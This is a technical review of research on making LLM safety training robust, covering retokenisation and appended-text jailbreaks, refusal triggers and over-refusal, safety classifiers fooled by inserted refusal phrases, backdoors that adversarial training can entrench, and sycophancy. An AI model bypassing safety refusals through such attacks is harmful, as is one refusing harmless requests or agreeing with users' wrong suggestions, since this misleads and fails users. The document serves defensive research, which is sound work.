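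The second proposition concerns retokenising only the prompt. Let Z be the prompt, t_Z its random split, X the continuation, t_c(X) the continuation's standard split, and μ the true distribution of continuations. Then:

E[−log P(t_c(X)|t_Z)] = H(X|Z) + E[KL(μ(·|Z) ‖ P(·|t_Z))] + E[−log P(t_c(X)|X, t_Z)]

H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about the continuation that remains once the prompt is known. The other two terms can both be zero if the model predicts continuations correctly after every split and always writes them in standard tokens, so the lowest possible loss is the same as in ordinary training. If the two equally likely splits are in the prompt, they add no loss as long as the model responds to both in the same way.

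The result also holds if training uses the worst split of each prompt instead of a random one, so adversarial training on splits avoids the wrong labels that word substitutions can produce. But the result describes the best possible model, and fine-tuning a model of limited size can still make it worse at other tasks.

Wolf and colleagues also found that models trained on heavily split answers produced between 42% and 92% of their output tokens in non-standard splits, compared with fewer than 0.1% for models trained on retokenised prompts only.

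### Matching outputs or hidden states

Their consistency training needs no labels. A frozen reference copy of the model receives each prompt in its standard tokenisation, and training penalises the model for behaving differently from that copy when the same prompt is tokenised in other ways.

In the output-based version, the reference model first writes a continuation y of up to 128 tokens. For a split t_i, the penalty adds up the divergence between the two models' predictions at each position j:

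D_i = Σ_j KL(P_ref(·|t_c, y_<j) ‖ P_θ(·|t_i, y_<j))

Here t_c is the standard split of the prompt and y_<j is the continuation before position j. The representation-based version compares hidden states h instead, and averages this ratio over layers and positions:

‖h_θ(t_i) − h_ref(t_c)‖² / ‖h_ref(t_c)‖²

One variant compares only the states at the last token of the prompt, and another also compares those along the continuation.

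For each prompt, the program draws eight random splits, computes the penalty for each, and keeps the two largest. It then minimises the average of those two and the penalty D_0 for the standard split:

L = (D_0 + D_(1) + D_(2)) / 3

D_0 helps preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. Training on the largest penalties resembles the inner maximisation of adversarial training, but the program picks from eight random candidates instead of searching.

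This selection had no detectable effect on robustness. When Wolf and colleagues trained on all eight splits equally, the attack described below succeeded on 2.0% of prompts. With the selection, it succeeded on 1.0%, 3.0% and 2.0% in three training runs. The selection did reduce computation, because the program computed gradients for three versions of each prompt instead of nine. The experiment supports training on varied splits but gives no evidence that concentrating on the worst ones helps. A real search during training might find much harder cases than the worst two of eight random draws.

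### Robustness and its cost

The main test used 200 harmful requests that were not in the training data. For each trained model, a separate automated search looked for tokenisations that would make the model comply. Another language model judged whether the responses were unsafe. In a small sample checked by hand, only about 70% of the responses it called unsafe really were, so the absolute rates of unsafe responses are probably too high.

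These are the results for OLMo-2-7B. The third column gives refusals of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and the last two give the change in percentage points on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions:

| Training | Attack success | Safe prompts refused | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% | | |
| Consistency, standard splits only | 32.5% | 10.2% | −4.2 | −6.7 |
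| *StochasTok* on prompts and answers | 20.5% | 10.8% | −17.3 | −17.6 |
| Given answers, retokenised prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% | −12.8 | −18.5 |
| Output consistency | 2.0% | 6.8% | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Hidden states, last prompt token | 3.8% | 6.4% | −4.7 | −12.4 |

Training for output consistency lowered accuracy about as much as the same kind of training without any retokenised prompts, so much of the loss may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the invariance. Training on given answers made the model equally robust but lowered accuracy more. Its high rate of refusing safe prompts comes from one training run, and two other runs gave 9.2% and 11.0%.

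Smaller models lost more accuracy. Matching hidden states at the last prompt token lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MMLU by 29 points and gemma-3-4b's on GSM8K by 54. Also matching states along the continuation reduced these losses to 0.5 and 7.7 points.

The training splits also had to differ greatly from the standard one. After output consistency training, the attack still succeeded on 16.5% of requests when the training splits made prompts only 1.28 times as long on average, but on 2.0% when they made prompts 3.62 times as long. *StochasTok* in the table used light splitting, so its weaker result is little evidence of how well the method works with heavier splitting.

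Even the robust models did not treat every tokenisation alike. Output consistency reduced the median sensitivity to retokenisation by 73% on instructions like those in training, but by only 34% to 41% on encyclopaedia text, code and school arithmetic.

Adding more splits did not make up for having fewer prompts either. With an eighth of the prompts and eight times as many splits of each, the attack's success rate against Llama-3.2-3B rose from 2.2% to 20.6%, and the drop in the model's GSM8K score grew from 7.5 points to 25.9. This fits the second proposition, since a new split of a prompt contains no new information about how to answer it. The number of prompts had almost no effect on the results of matching hidden states along the continuation.

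### Transfer to changes in the text

Robustness to retokenisation carried over to random spelling errors, which change the text as well as its tokens. Before output consistency training, the model gave unsafe responses to 19.5% of harmful requests containing eight random character substitutions each. After training it gave none, although no training prompt had contained such errors.

Transfer to deliberate attacks was less reliable. One of these appends text to the request, chosen by an automated search. It succeeded at these rates:

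| Model | No training | Output consistency | Hidden states, last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.5% | 81.6% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| gemma-3-4b | 46.5% | 73.5% | 24.5% |

Wolf and colleagues conclude that matching hidden states at the last prompt token is the only objective that lowers the success rate of both kinds of attack on all three models. But 41% of gemma-3-4b's responses to the appended-text attack were degenerate, for example a single token repeated. The researchers reasonably did not count these as successful attacks, but a model that produces degenerate text under attack isn't robust in a useful sense.

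### Why harmless prompts were not enough

The training mixture contained both ordinary instructions and harmful requests. With ordinary instructions alone, output consistency lowered the attack's success only from 40.0% to 31.5%. On prompts with spelling errors, the resulting model gave unsafe responses 26.5% of the time, more often than the untrained model.

Yet this training did make the model's hidden states smoother. In the final layer, it cut the squared distance between retokenised harmful requests and their standard versions by about three quarters. But a model can still comply with a retokenised request after its hidden state has moved closer to the standard one. Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has two numbers and the model refuses only when the second is positive. The standard prompt gives (10, 1) and a retokenised one gives (6, −1), at a squared distance of 20. If training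 moves the second state to (10, −1), the squared distance falls to 4, but the model still complies.

To check whether something similar happens in the real model, Wolf and colleagues used probes, which are simple linear classifiers that try to read a property from the hidden states. One probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and another sorted harmful requests into six topics. They fitted both on the untrained model with standard splits, then applied them unchanged to 63 other harmful requests:

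| Split, untrained model | Recognised as harmful | Topic correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, equally many added tokens | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Found by the attack | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Random splitting weakened both the signal associated with refusal and the topic signal. The attack weakened the refusal signal further but not the topic signal, so the model still represented what the request was about. After consistency training on the full mixture, the original harmfulness probe detected 79% to 98% of attacked requests, depending on the objective. After training on ordinary instructions alone, it detected 33.3%, almost the same as with no training.

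Wolf and colleagues also tested whether the weakened signal causes the failure. They took 80 attacked requests that had produced unsafe responses and added the missing refusal direction back to the untrained model's hidden states. The model then refused 78.7% of them and gave unsafe responses to 5.0%. Adding a random direction of the same length left 92.5% of the responses unsafe. The model could therefore still refuse, but the attacked splits failed to trigger refusal. Adding the direction would be a poor defence because, at the same strength, it made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts.

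## Does adversarial safety training teach meaning or surface cues?

A model that refuses a harmful request in its standard tokenisation may comply when the same text is split into unusual tokens. Its refusals therefore depend partly on surface cues. As a result, it may miss a harmful request that someone has reworded, or refuse a harmless one that looks harmful, which is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Safety training that makes a model reject more harmful requests can also make it reject more harmless prompts like this one.

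Adversarial safety training searches only for changes that make a model comply with harmful requests. A model that refused everything would pass every such test and would be perfectly smooth, like the classifier that outputs "dog" for every input. Only harmless examples in training, or a penalty for departing from the original model, rule out this solution. A fair evaluation therefore measures both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Many researchers measure over-refusal with XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

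### Cues left by ordinary safety training

Ordinary safety training fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, without searching for the worst-case version of each request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies what else the model learns from these pairs. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". Because these phrases are also paired with a refusal, the model may come to treat them as reasons to refuse. Xue and colleagues call such cues refusal triggers.

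To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training requests and keep everything else. They then had it reword the results in three steps, each further from the original. The table gives the share of these harmless prompts that an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, which rarely refuses anything, refused before and after safety training:

| Prompt | Before training | Harmful examples only | Harmless examples given 80% of the weight |
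|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Slightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Reworded further | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Only the general topic kept | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The middle column mostly shows that a model trained only on refusals refuses almost everything. The last column is better evidence for the triggers, because refusals fell as the prompts became less similar to the training requests.

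A single word can also have a large effect on refusals. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added an unrelated alarming word to the end of 130 harmful prompts that eight models had answered. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. In a separate experiment, they replaced one word in harmless prompts that a model had refused with a synonym that had no harmful associations. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, whereas replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2.

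The synonym experiment is a cleaner test of surface cues because the synonyms kept the meaning, whereas an added word can change what the user seems to want. In a related test on harmless prompts, 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of the request. However, the researchers deliberately chose influential words for the synonym experiment, so a typical word probably has a smaller effect. They also found that different alarming words shifted the hidden states in a similar direction just before the response. Subtracting this shared shift removed 41% to 92% of the rise in refusals.

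Models can still respond to meaning when they refuse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harmfulness and alarming wording separately, and found that refusals depended mainly on harmfulness. Alarming wording had a smaller effect, mostly seen in refusals of harmless requests.

Safety classifiers, which label a model's responses as harmful or not, can learn to treat a surface cue as a sign of safety. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the training set WildGuardMix, where all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". A classifier can fit these data by treating refusal phrases as proof of safety, even though a response can contain both an apology and harmful content.

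Feng and colleagues added short refusal phrases to responses that people had labelled harmful, without changing anything else. At least one of three such phrases changed the verdict of WildGuard-7B, a classifier trained on this dataset, from harmful to unharmful on 37.7% of the responses. Three control phrases did so on only 0.7%. WildGuard-7B had originally flagged 67.4% of the harmful responses, so the refusal phrases reversed more than half of its correct verdicts.

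Two classifiers trained on another dataset, Aegis2, had rates of 5.6% and 4.9%, close to their control rates of 5.3% and 3.6%. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe responses that explain a danger, offer other help or change the subject, so its safe responses are not all stock refusals. The classifiers also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that these responses lowered the rates. Feng and colleagues also weakened the shortcut without retraining. Suppressing a small set of internal components in seven classifiers cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little effect on their ability to recognise real refusals.

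The wording of refusals in training may matter for chat models too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided training responses into a stock refusal and an explanation of why the request was harmful. Training only on the explanations reduced false refusals while keeping safety comparable. Unlike a stock refusal, an explanation has to be specific to what is wrong with the request.

### Perturbing embeddings and hidden states

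The studies above concern ordinary training, so they don't show whether adversarial training makes the rule better. The first practical methods for large chat models date from 2024. An earlier method, R2D2, searched for harmful changes to the text itself, which took about 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial example. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the token embeddings instead, which took 20. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises:

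−E[log p_θ(y|x + δ) − log p_θ(ŷ|x + δ)] − E[log p_θ(y_u|x_u)]

Here x is a harmful request, y is a refusal and ŷ is a harmful response. The perturbation δ is the one the search finds, within a size limit, that makes ŷ most likely. The first expectation trains the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful response. The last term trains it on ordinary prompts x_u with good answers y_u to keep it useful.

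They tested the models on 40 harmful requests with several automated attacks, including one that appends text to a request and one in which another model rewrites it. The table gives results before and after training, in per cent except for MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10:

| Model | Appended-text attack succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | MMLU | MT-Bench | Simple harmless requests answered |
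|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70, 5 | 27.5, 15 | 38.9, 38.3 | 5.8, 4.6 | 100, 100 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25, 5 | 40, 40 | 69.4, 67.3 | 8.1, 7.4 | 97.5, 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5, 17.5 | 90, 77.5 | 54.3, 50.7 | 6.7, 5.8 | 100, 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5, 5 | 10, 0 | 43.2, 43.0 | 6.3, 6.0 | 97.5, 95 |

Training on perturbed embeddings protected models much better against appended text than against rewritten requests, and Phi-3-mini remained as vulnerable to rewriting as before. This is not surprising, because a request's rewordings lie outside the ball of perturbations around its embeddings. Fine-tuning Gemma-2B without perturbations gave almost no protection, so the perturbations themselves mattered.

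A variant called CAPO penalises departures from the original model instead of training on ordinary prompts. On Mistral-7B, it cut the rewriting attack's success rate to 7.5%, but the model then answered only about 64% of the simple harmless requests.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a case in which adversarial training taught a model a surface cue. Most harmful requests in the training data were commands that began with phrases such as "Tell me". A model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It answered only 17 of 40 harmless commands. Researchers can overlook such refusals because they usually run standard tests such as MMLU without the formatting that marks a chat. With that formatting, the same model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions.

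Other researchers perturbed the hidden states instead, hoping that deeper layers represent a request's meaning more directly than its wording. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used an untargeted search for the change that most raises the loss on a correct output. They trained a classifier to recognise descriptions of people being injured and tested it on examples that people had written to fool such classifiers. Across different trade-offs between ordinary and adversarial performance, the improvement was only 1.1% larger than with perturbed embeddings. The results also depended on which layer they perturbed.

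In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead used a targeted search for changes to the hidden states that make a particular harmful response likely, then trained the model to refuse despite those changes. They perturbed the embeddings and four layers of Llama-3-8B. Compared with ordinary refusal training, this reduced the rewriting attack's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3% and the appended-text attack's from 3.9% to 0.9%. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.9% to 61.3%.

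The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. But later researchers found that the released model answered about half of the XSTest prompts or fewer, considerably fewer than the original Llama. Similar style is evidently easier for the model to handle than the alarming words and topics in XSTest.

### When training sharpens a hidden trigger

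Training can also make a bad rule more precise without removing it. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone plants in training to switch on unwanted behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built a model that behaved harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more exactly, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that this could strengthen the backdoor.

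If the search finds prompts that cause harmful behaviour but lack the real trigger, adversarial training penalises the behaviour only on those prompts. A model can satisfy this objective by responding to a narrower cue. Its output then changes more sharply between prompts with the trigger and similar prompts without it, even though the model looks safer on every prompt in the training set.

Casper and colleagues also saw some entrenchment. They trained Llama-2-7B to produce nonsense text after each of eight keywords, then fine-tuned it on clean data. In some settings, applying random, embedding or hidden-state perturbations during this fine-tuning made the model reproduce the nonsense text more readily. With the same keywords, hidden-state perturbations removed the behaviour better than embedding perturbations on one dataset but worse on another.

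The targeted method worked much more reliably. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had planted keywords that triggered harmful answers. They trained each model to prefer harmless answers, with and without hidden-state perturbations, and scored its responses with a reward model. For one keyword, the average score on prompts containing it rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with preference training alone and to 2.78 with the perturbations. The perturbations did little damage on prompts without the keyword, where the scores were 1.48, 4.13 and 3.92 respectively. In the weakest case, the score with the keyword rose only from −4.59 to about zero.

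A perturbation of the hidden states can switch on the planted behaviour directly, so developers can train against it without knowing the keyword. But the search still needs a description of the behaviour. Here the behaviour was giving harmful answers, and the researchers had a general set of such answers to aim for. They suggest that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but an experiment on five smaller models with different triggers can't support a claim that strong. Developers who don't know what kind of behaviour to look for can only use untargeted perturbations, which had mixed results.

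### Covering more of the harmful requests

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have focused on searching thoroughly around each training request, when the bigger problem is that a small training set poorly represents the range of possible harmful requests. A model may resist an elaborate attack but still answer a harmful request when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense.

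Hu and colleagues' remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates more requests before perturbing them. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, to produce many requests that would suit a given response. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 most effective. They then applied a version of CAT to the resulting 1,600 prompts, with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations.

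They also prove a bound on the difference between the average worst-case loss on real harmful requests, R_real, and on generated ones, R_gen:

|R_real − R_gen| ≤ 2Mε

M is a limit on the size of the loss, and ε is the average total variation distance between the real and generated requests for the same response. If M were 10 and ε were 0.05, the two losses could differ by at most 1. Measuring ε would require the true distribution of harmful requests, which nobody has. The method's loss also contains logarithms of probabilities, which have no lower limit. The bound explains why a realistic generator should help, but it doesn't guarantee the method's performance.

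These are the results for Llama-3-8B on 100 other harmful requests. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one of five attacks succeeded:

| Training | Generated prompts succeed | Any attack succeeds | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Generated prompts without perturbations | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
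| DAT | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Generated prompts and perturbations protected against different attacks, and only the combination lowered the overall attack success rate. On Llama, the combination caused no more over-refusal than CAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the overall rate was 93% with CAT and 18% with DAT, but the share of XSTest prompts the model answered fell from 54.4% with CAT to 46.4% with DAT. The original model answered 74.8%.

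The benefit depended on how effective the training prompts were, as well as how many there were. Training on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour made the model resist 39% of generated prompts, compared with 78% for the 16 most effective. With a single effective prompt, it resisted 46%. But most of DAT's advantage over CAT appeared on prompts from the same kind of generator that had supplied its training data. The main comparison did not include translated or past-tense requests, which had motivated the method, so it remains unclear how far the coverage extends.

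*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) later tested the released DAT models with its own versions of the attacks and found less protection. At least one attack succeeded on 47% of requests for Llama and 44% for Qwen, compared with 36% and 18% in the original paper. Much of the difference came from the rewriting attack, which succeeded on 38% of requests for Llama and 35% for Qwen, up from 8% and 0% in the original paper.

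Another option is to give more weight to the hardest examples already in the data, much as minimax training did for word overlap. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell et al., 2026) weights each adversarial example in proportion to exp(loss/τ). Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. With τ = 1, the hardest gets about 95% of the weight, and with τ = 4 it gets about 48%. The method adjusts τ during training. On Mistral-7B, it cut CAPO's average attack success from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version cut attack success to 0% but answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. Another version cut it from 6.25% to 4.5% and stayed about as useful as the model trained with CAT.

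A model can also learn surface cues from the attacks used in training. *CHASE* (2026) trained a model against an attacker that was itself trained by reinforcement learning, and reports that this gave broader robustness than training on fixed attack templates. But the model refused many harmless prompts involving fiction, games or role-play, which are common ways to disguise harmful requests. It had learned from the attacks that these framings predict harm, even though most stories are harmless.

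### More than a stock refusal?

CAT and DAT train the model towards a fixed refusal, so low attack success might mean only that the model has learned to repeat one sentence. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested this by sampling 100,000 responses from each model to plain harmful requests. The DAT version of Qwen gave the same response 99.7% of the time and produced 268 distinct responses, compared with 99,699 from the original model.

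They also measured the probability each model assigned to a fixed set of refusals. Relative to the original Qwen, DAT raised the log-probability of its own usual refusal by 4.0 nats per token, but lowered that of generic refusals by 45.5. It had therefore learned to produce a particular sentence instead of becoming more likely to refuse in general. This doesn't show that it judges harm poorly, because a model could judge harm accurately and still word every refusal the same way.

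Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) replaces the fixed sentence with the model's own behaviour on the unaltered request:

1. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response to an altered harmful request.
2. A frozen copy, called the teacher, receives the original request. At each position in the student's response, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. If a judge considers the response harmful, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
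4. On harmless prompts, both copies see the same text, and training keeps the student close to the teacher.

The loss at each position is roughly KL(p ‖ q), where p is the student's next-token distribution and q is the teacher's. Suppose the student assigns probability 0.9 to a token that continues the harmful answer and 0.1 to one that begins a refusal, while the teacher assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is about 1.15, and the student can lower it by raising the probability of the refusal token. The student therefore gets feedback after it has started to comply, where training on a fixed refusal provides little.

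The paper proves that the student's probability of eventually refusing, r_S, is close to the teacher's, r_T, if their remaining responses have similar distributions:

|r_S − r_T| ≤ √(K/2)

K is the total divergence over the rest of the response. If K is 0.02, the probabilities differ by at most 0.1. If K is 2, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The result also depends on a teacher that refuses reliably, and the actual training only approximates K.

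The table compares the methods under the same tests:

| Model and training | Any attack succeeds | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 14% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, latent adversarial training | 96% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 8% | 44.0% |

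ASD made varied refusals more likely, and the Qwen version more often returned to refusing after a compliant opening. But ASD's training used the same families of attack as the test, though with different requests. Its largest advantage over DAT on both models was against the rewriting attack, which DAT's training did not include.

The more varied refusals did not come with a better ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Qwen trained with ASD refused 68% of harmless prompts in which a word such as "kill" has another meaning, compared with 20% with DAT and 8% for the original model. For figurative language, the rates were 64%, 28% and 4%. In one case, the model called stopping a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands to do it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues caution that such errors suggest sensitivity to surface cues but don't identify the rule behind them.

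### Harmless examples set the boundary

After one round of ASD training, Llama answered 75.6% of XSTest prompts if the training data included harmless prompts and none if it didn't. For a version trained on fixed refusals, removing the harmless prompts lowered the rate from 40.4% to 1.2%. The harmless prompts prevented near-universal refusal, but they were ordinary conversations, which rarely contain the misleading words and topics that cause over-refusal.

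Xue and colleagues therefore trained on harmless prompts made from the harmful training requests themselves. They compared 248 of these with about 22,000 general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca, again using the uncensored Llama-3-8B:

| Test | Before safety training | General examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user prompts refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
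| Harmless prompts that look harmful, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful prompts answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal but led to a few more harmful answers. Refusal rates in these tests remained higher than the original model's, although the paper describes them as lower. The comparison may also overstate the method's benefit, because a model that refuses 96% of mathematics problems after training on 22,000 harmless instructions has been unusually poorly trained, and because the researchers counted refusals by keywords. An uncensored Qwen model showed the same pattern.

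Matched examples pair a misleading cue for refusal with a request the model should answer, just as swapped sentences paired high word overlap with the opposite label. Training on more harmful requests can't provide this evidence, whether or not their hidden states are perturbed, because the correct response to each is still a refusal.

Wider coverage is most useful when a model misses realistic rewordings, and perturbing hidden states is most useful when developers know the harmful behaviour but not the cue that triggers it. Both can increase over-refusal, so both need harmless examples that share cues with the harmful ones. ASD's training on Llama came closest to this combination, because half of its harmless prompts resembled harmful requests. That model still answered only 44% of XSTest, though the experiment did not isolate the effect of those prompts. Nobody appears to have tested training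 with a matched harmless example for each adversarial request. Such a test would show whether a model can learn to ignore the shared cues and remain robust.

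## When does smoothing make a model generalise worse?

A model with very stable answers can still fail on new inputs in two ways. It may keep an answer that should have changed, for example by predicting "entailment" even after someone replaces a key word with its opposite. It may also rely on a feature that small changes rarely disturb but that doesn't determine the right answer, such as the background of a photograph. Most of the evidence about the first failure comes from language models, while most of the evidence about the second comes from images.

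### Fickle and obstinate errors

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call an error fickle if the model changes its answer when the right answer stays the same. They call it obstinate if the model keeps its answer when the right answer changes. If f is the model, O gives the true label, and x̃ is an altered version of an example x that the model classifies correctly, then:

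- fickle error: f(x̃) ≠ f(x) and O(x̃) = O(x)
- obstinate error: f(x̃) = f(x) and O(x̃) ≠ O(x)

One BERT model correctly judged that two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems were duplicates. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" in one question changed the model's answer to "non-duplicate", a fickle error. When "difference" was replaced with "sameness", the model still answered "duplicate", with a probability of 97.6%, an obstinate error.

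To see whether training against fickle errors causes obstinate ones, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and on QQP's question pairs. They used SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with synonyms at each training step. They then attacked the models in two ways. The synonym attack could replace any number of words and succeeded if the model changed its answer. The antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the model kept its answer. These are the results on MNLI, in per cent, with A2T, which searches for harmful synonyms during training, for comparison:

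| Training | BERT: accuracy | Synonym attack | Antonym attack | RoBERTa: accuracy | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| A2T | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 | 87.0 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| Balanced, pairwise | 84.0 | 26.7 | 35.5 | 87.2 | 27.3 | 38.7 |
| Balanced, triplet | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 | 87.4 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

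A synonym attack succeeds when a model changes its prediction even though the meaning is the same (a fickle error), and an antonym attack succeeds when the model keeps its prediction even though the meaning has changed (an obstinate error). Training with SAFER cut the success rate of synonym attacks by more than two thirds, but raised that of antonym attacks by 6 percentage points on BERT and 11 on RoBERTa. Both effects were stronger with smaller training batches, and there was a similar trade-off on QQP. Training with A2T reduced fickle errors by 11 to 15 points and left obstinate errors almost unchanged, so a moderate reduction in fickle errors need not cause more obstinate ones.

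Some of the antonym "errors" were probably correct answers. Chen and colleagues note that changing "great" to "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" doesn't affect whether the sentence entails a suggestion of outdoor activities. They left out MNLI's neutral examples and QQP's non-duplicates because an antonym would rarely change their labels. The remaining labelling mistakes should affect all the training methods similarly, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute error rates.

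### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Smoothing can make a model generalise worse when the perturbation set includes changes that reverse the right answer. Swapping a word for its antonym can do this while changing the text less than a faithful paraphrase would. If a model is right about x and gives the same answer to everything as close to x as the paraphrase, it must be wrong about the antonym version. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this also happens with images, where training a classifier to resist larger perturbations can make it miss changes that make people see a different object.

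Unlike such a ball, SAFER's perturbation set contains only sentences made by swapping in listed synonyms, so a model could in principle ignore every swap on the list and still respond to every antonym. The rise in obstinate errors therefore needs another explanation. The model may have learned a broader lesson than intended, that replacing a single word rarely matters. The list may also have contributed, because Chen and colleagues built it from words with similar embeddings, which can include opposites such as "good" and "bad". Any antonyms on the list would have directly trained the model to ignore a reversal of meaning.

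Their remedy, Balanced Adversarial Training, adds a contrastive penalty to the ordinary loss. If d is the distance between two inputs in the model's representation, the pairwise version is:

α d(x, x_f) + β max(0, m − d(x, x_o))

Here x_f is a version with synonyms, x_o is a version with an antonym, α and β are weights, and m is a margin, set to 1. The penalty pulls the synonym version towards the original and pushes the antonym version away. If both weights are 1, and the synonym version is 0.2 from the original and the antonym version is 0.3 from it, the penalty is 0.2 + (1 − 0.3) = 0.9. Moving the antonym version to a distance of 0.8 lowers the penalty to 0.4. The triplet version of the penalty compares the two distances with each other.

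Both versions cut antonym errors by 17 to 23 points with little change in accuracy. They also reduced synonym errors, but much less than SAFER did. Like the counterexamples that weakened the word-overlap rule, the method works by adding examples of changes that matter. Since the training and the attack both used antonyms, the results don't show whether the model also became more sensitive to a deleted "not" or to swapped nouns.

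### Four ways to train a model to ignore a hint

A user's opinion is harder to classify than a synonym or antonym, because it may or may not be informative. If a question comes with the remark "I think the answer is B", many models choose B even when they would otherwise have answered correctly. This tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy. Developers have used consistency training to reduce it, treating the remark as a superficial feature and training the model to answer as if it weren't there.

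James Chua and colleagues developed the simplest method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The model first answers the question without the hint. Fine-tuning then trains it to give the same answer when the hint is present. BCT needs no answer key, but it relies on the model's original answer being good.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a new method, activation consistency training (ACT), which matches hidden states instead of words. If h_{t,l}(p) is the hidden state at token t and layer l for prompt p, ACT minimises the average over tokens and layers of:

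‖h_{t,l}(prompt with hint) − h_{t,l}(prompt without hint)‖²

The second state comes from a frozen copy of the original model. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because matching all positions made the model behave erratically. The table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided agreeing with a wrong suggestion, followed by its ordinary accuracy on MMLU:

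| Model | No training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9, 61.0 | 61.7, 61.6 | 64.0, 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4, 76.9 | 80.0, 78.7 | 82.4, 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8, 81.4 | 79.5, 82.3 | 80.1, 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0, 90.3 | 89.2, 89.1 | 86.7, 87.8 |

The Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 points with either BCT or ACT. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, improved by 3.2 points with BCT. With ACT it improved by only 0.7 points, within the margin of error, and lost 2.5 points on MMLU. Irpan and colleagues warned that models trained in this way might generalise wrongly by ignoring too much, and said their tests for this were not exhaustive. Using BCT against attempts to bypass safety training also increased over-refusal.

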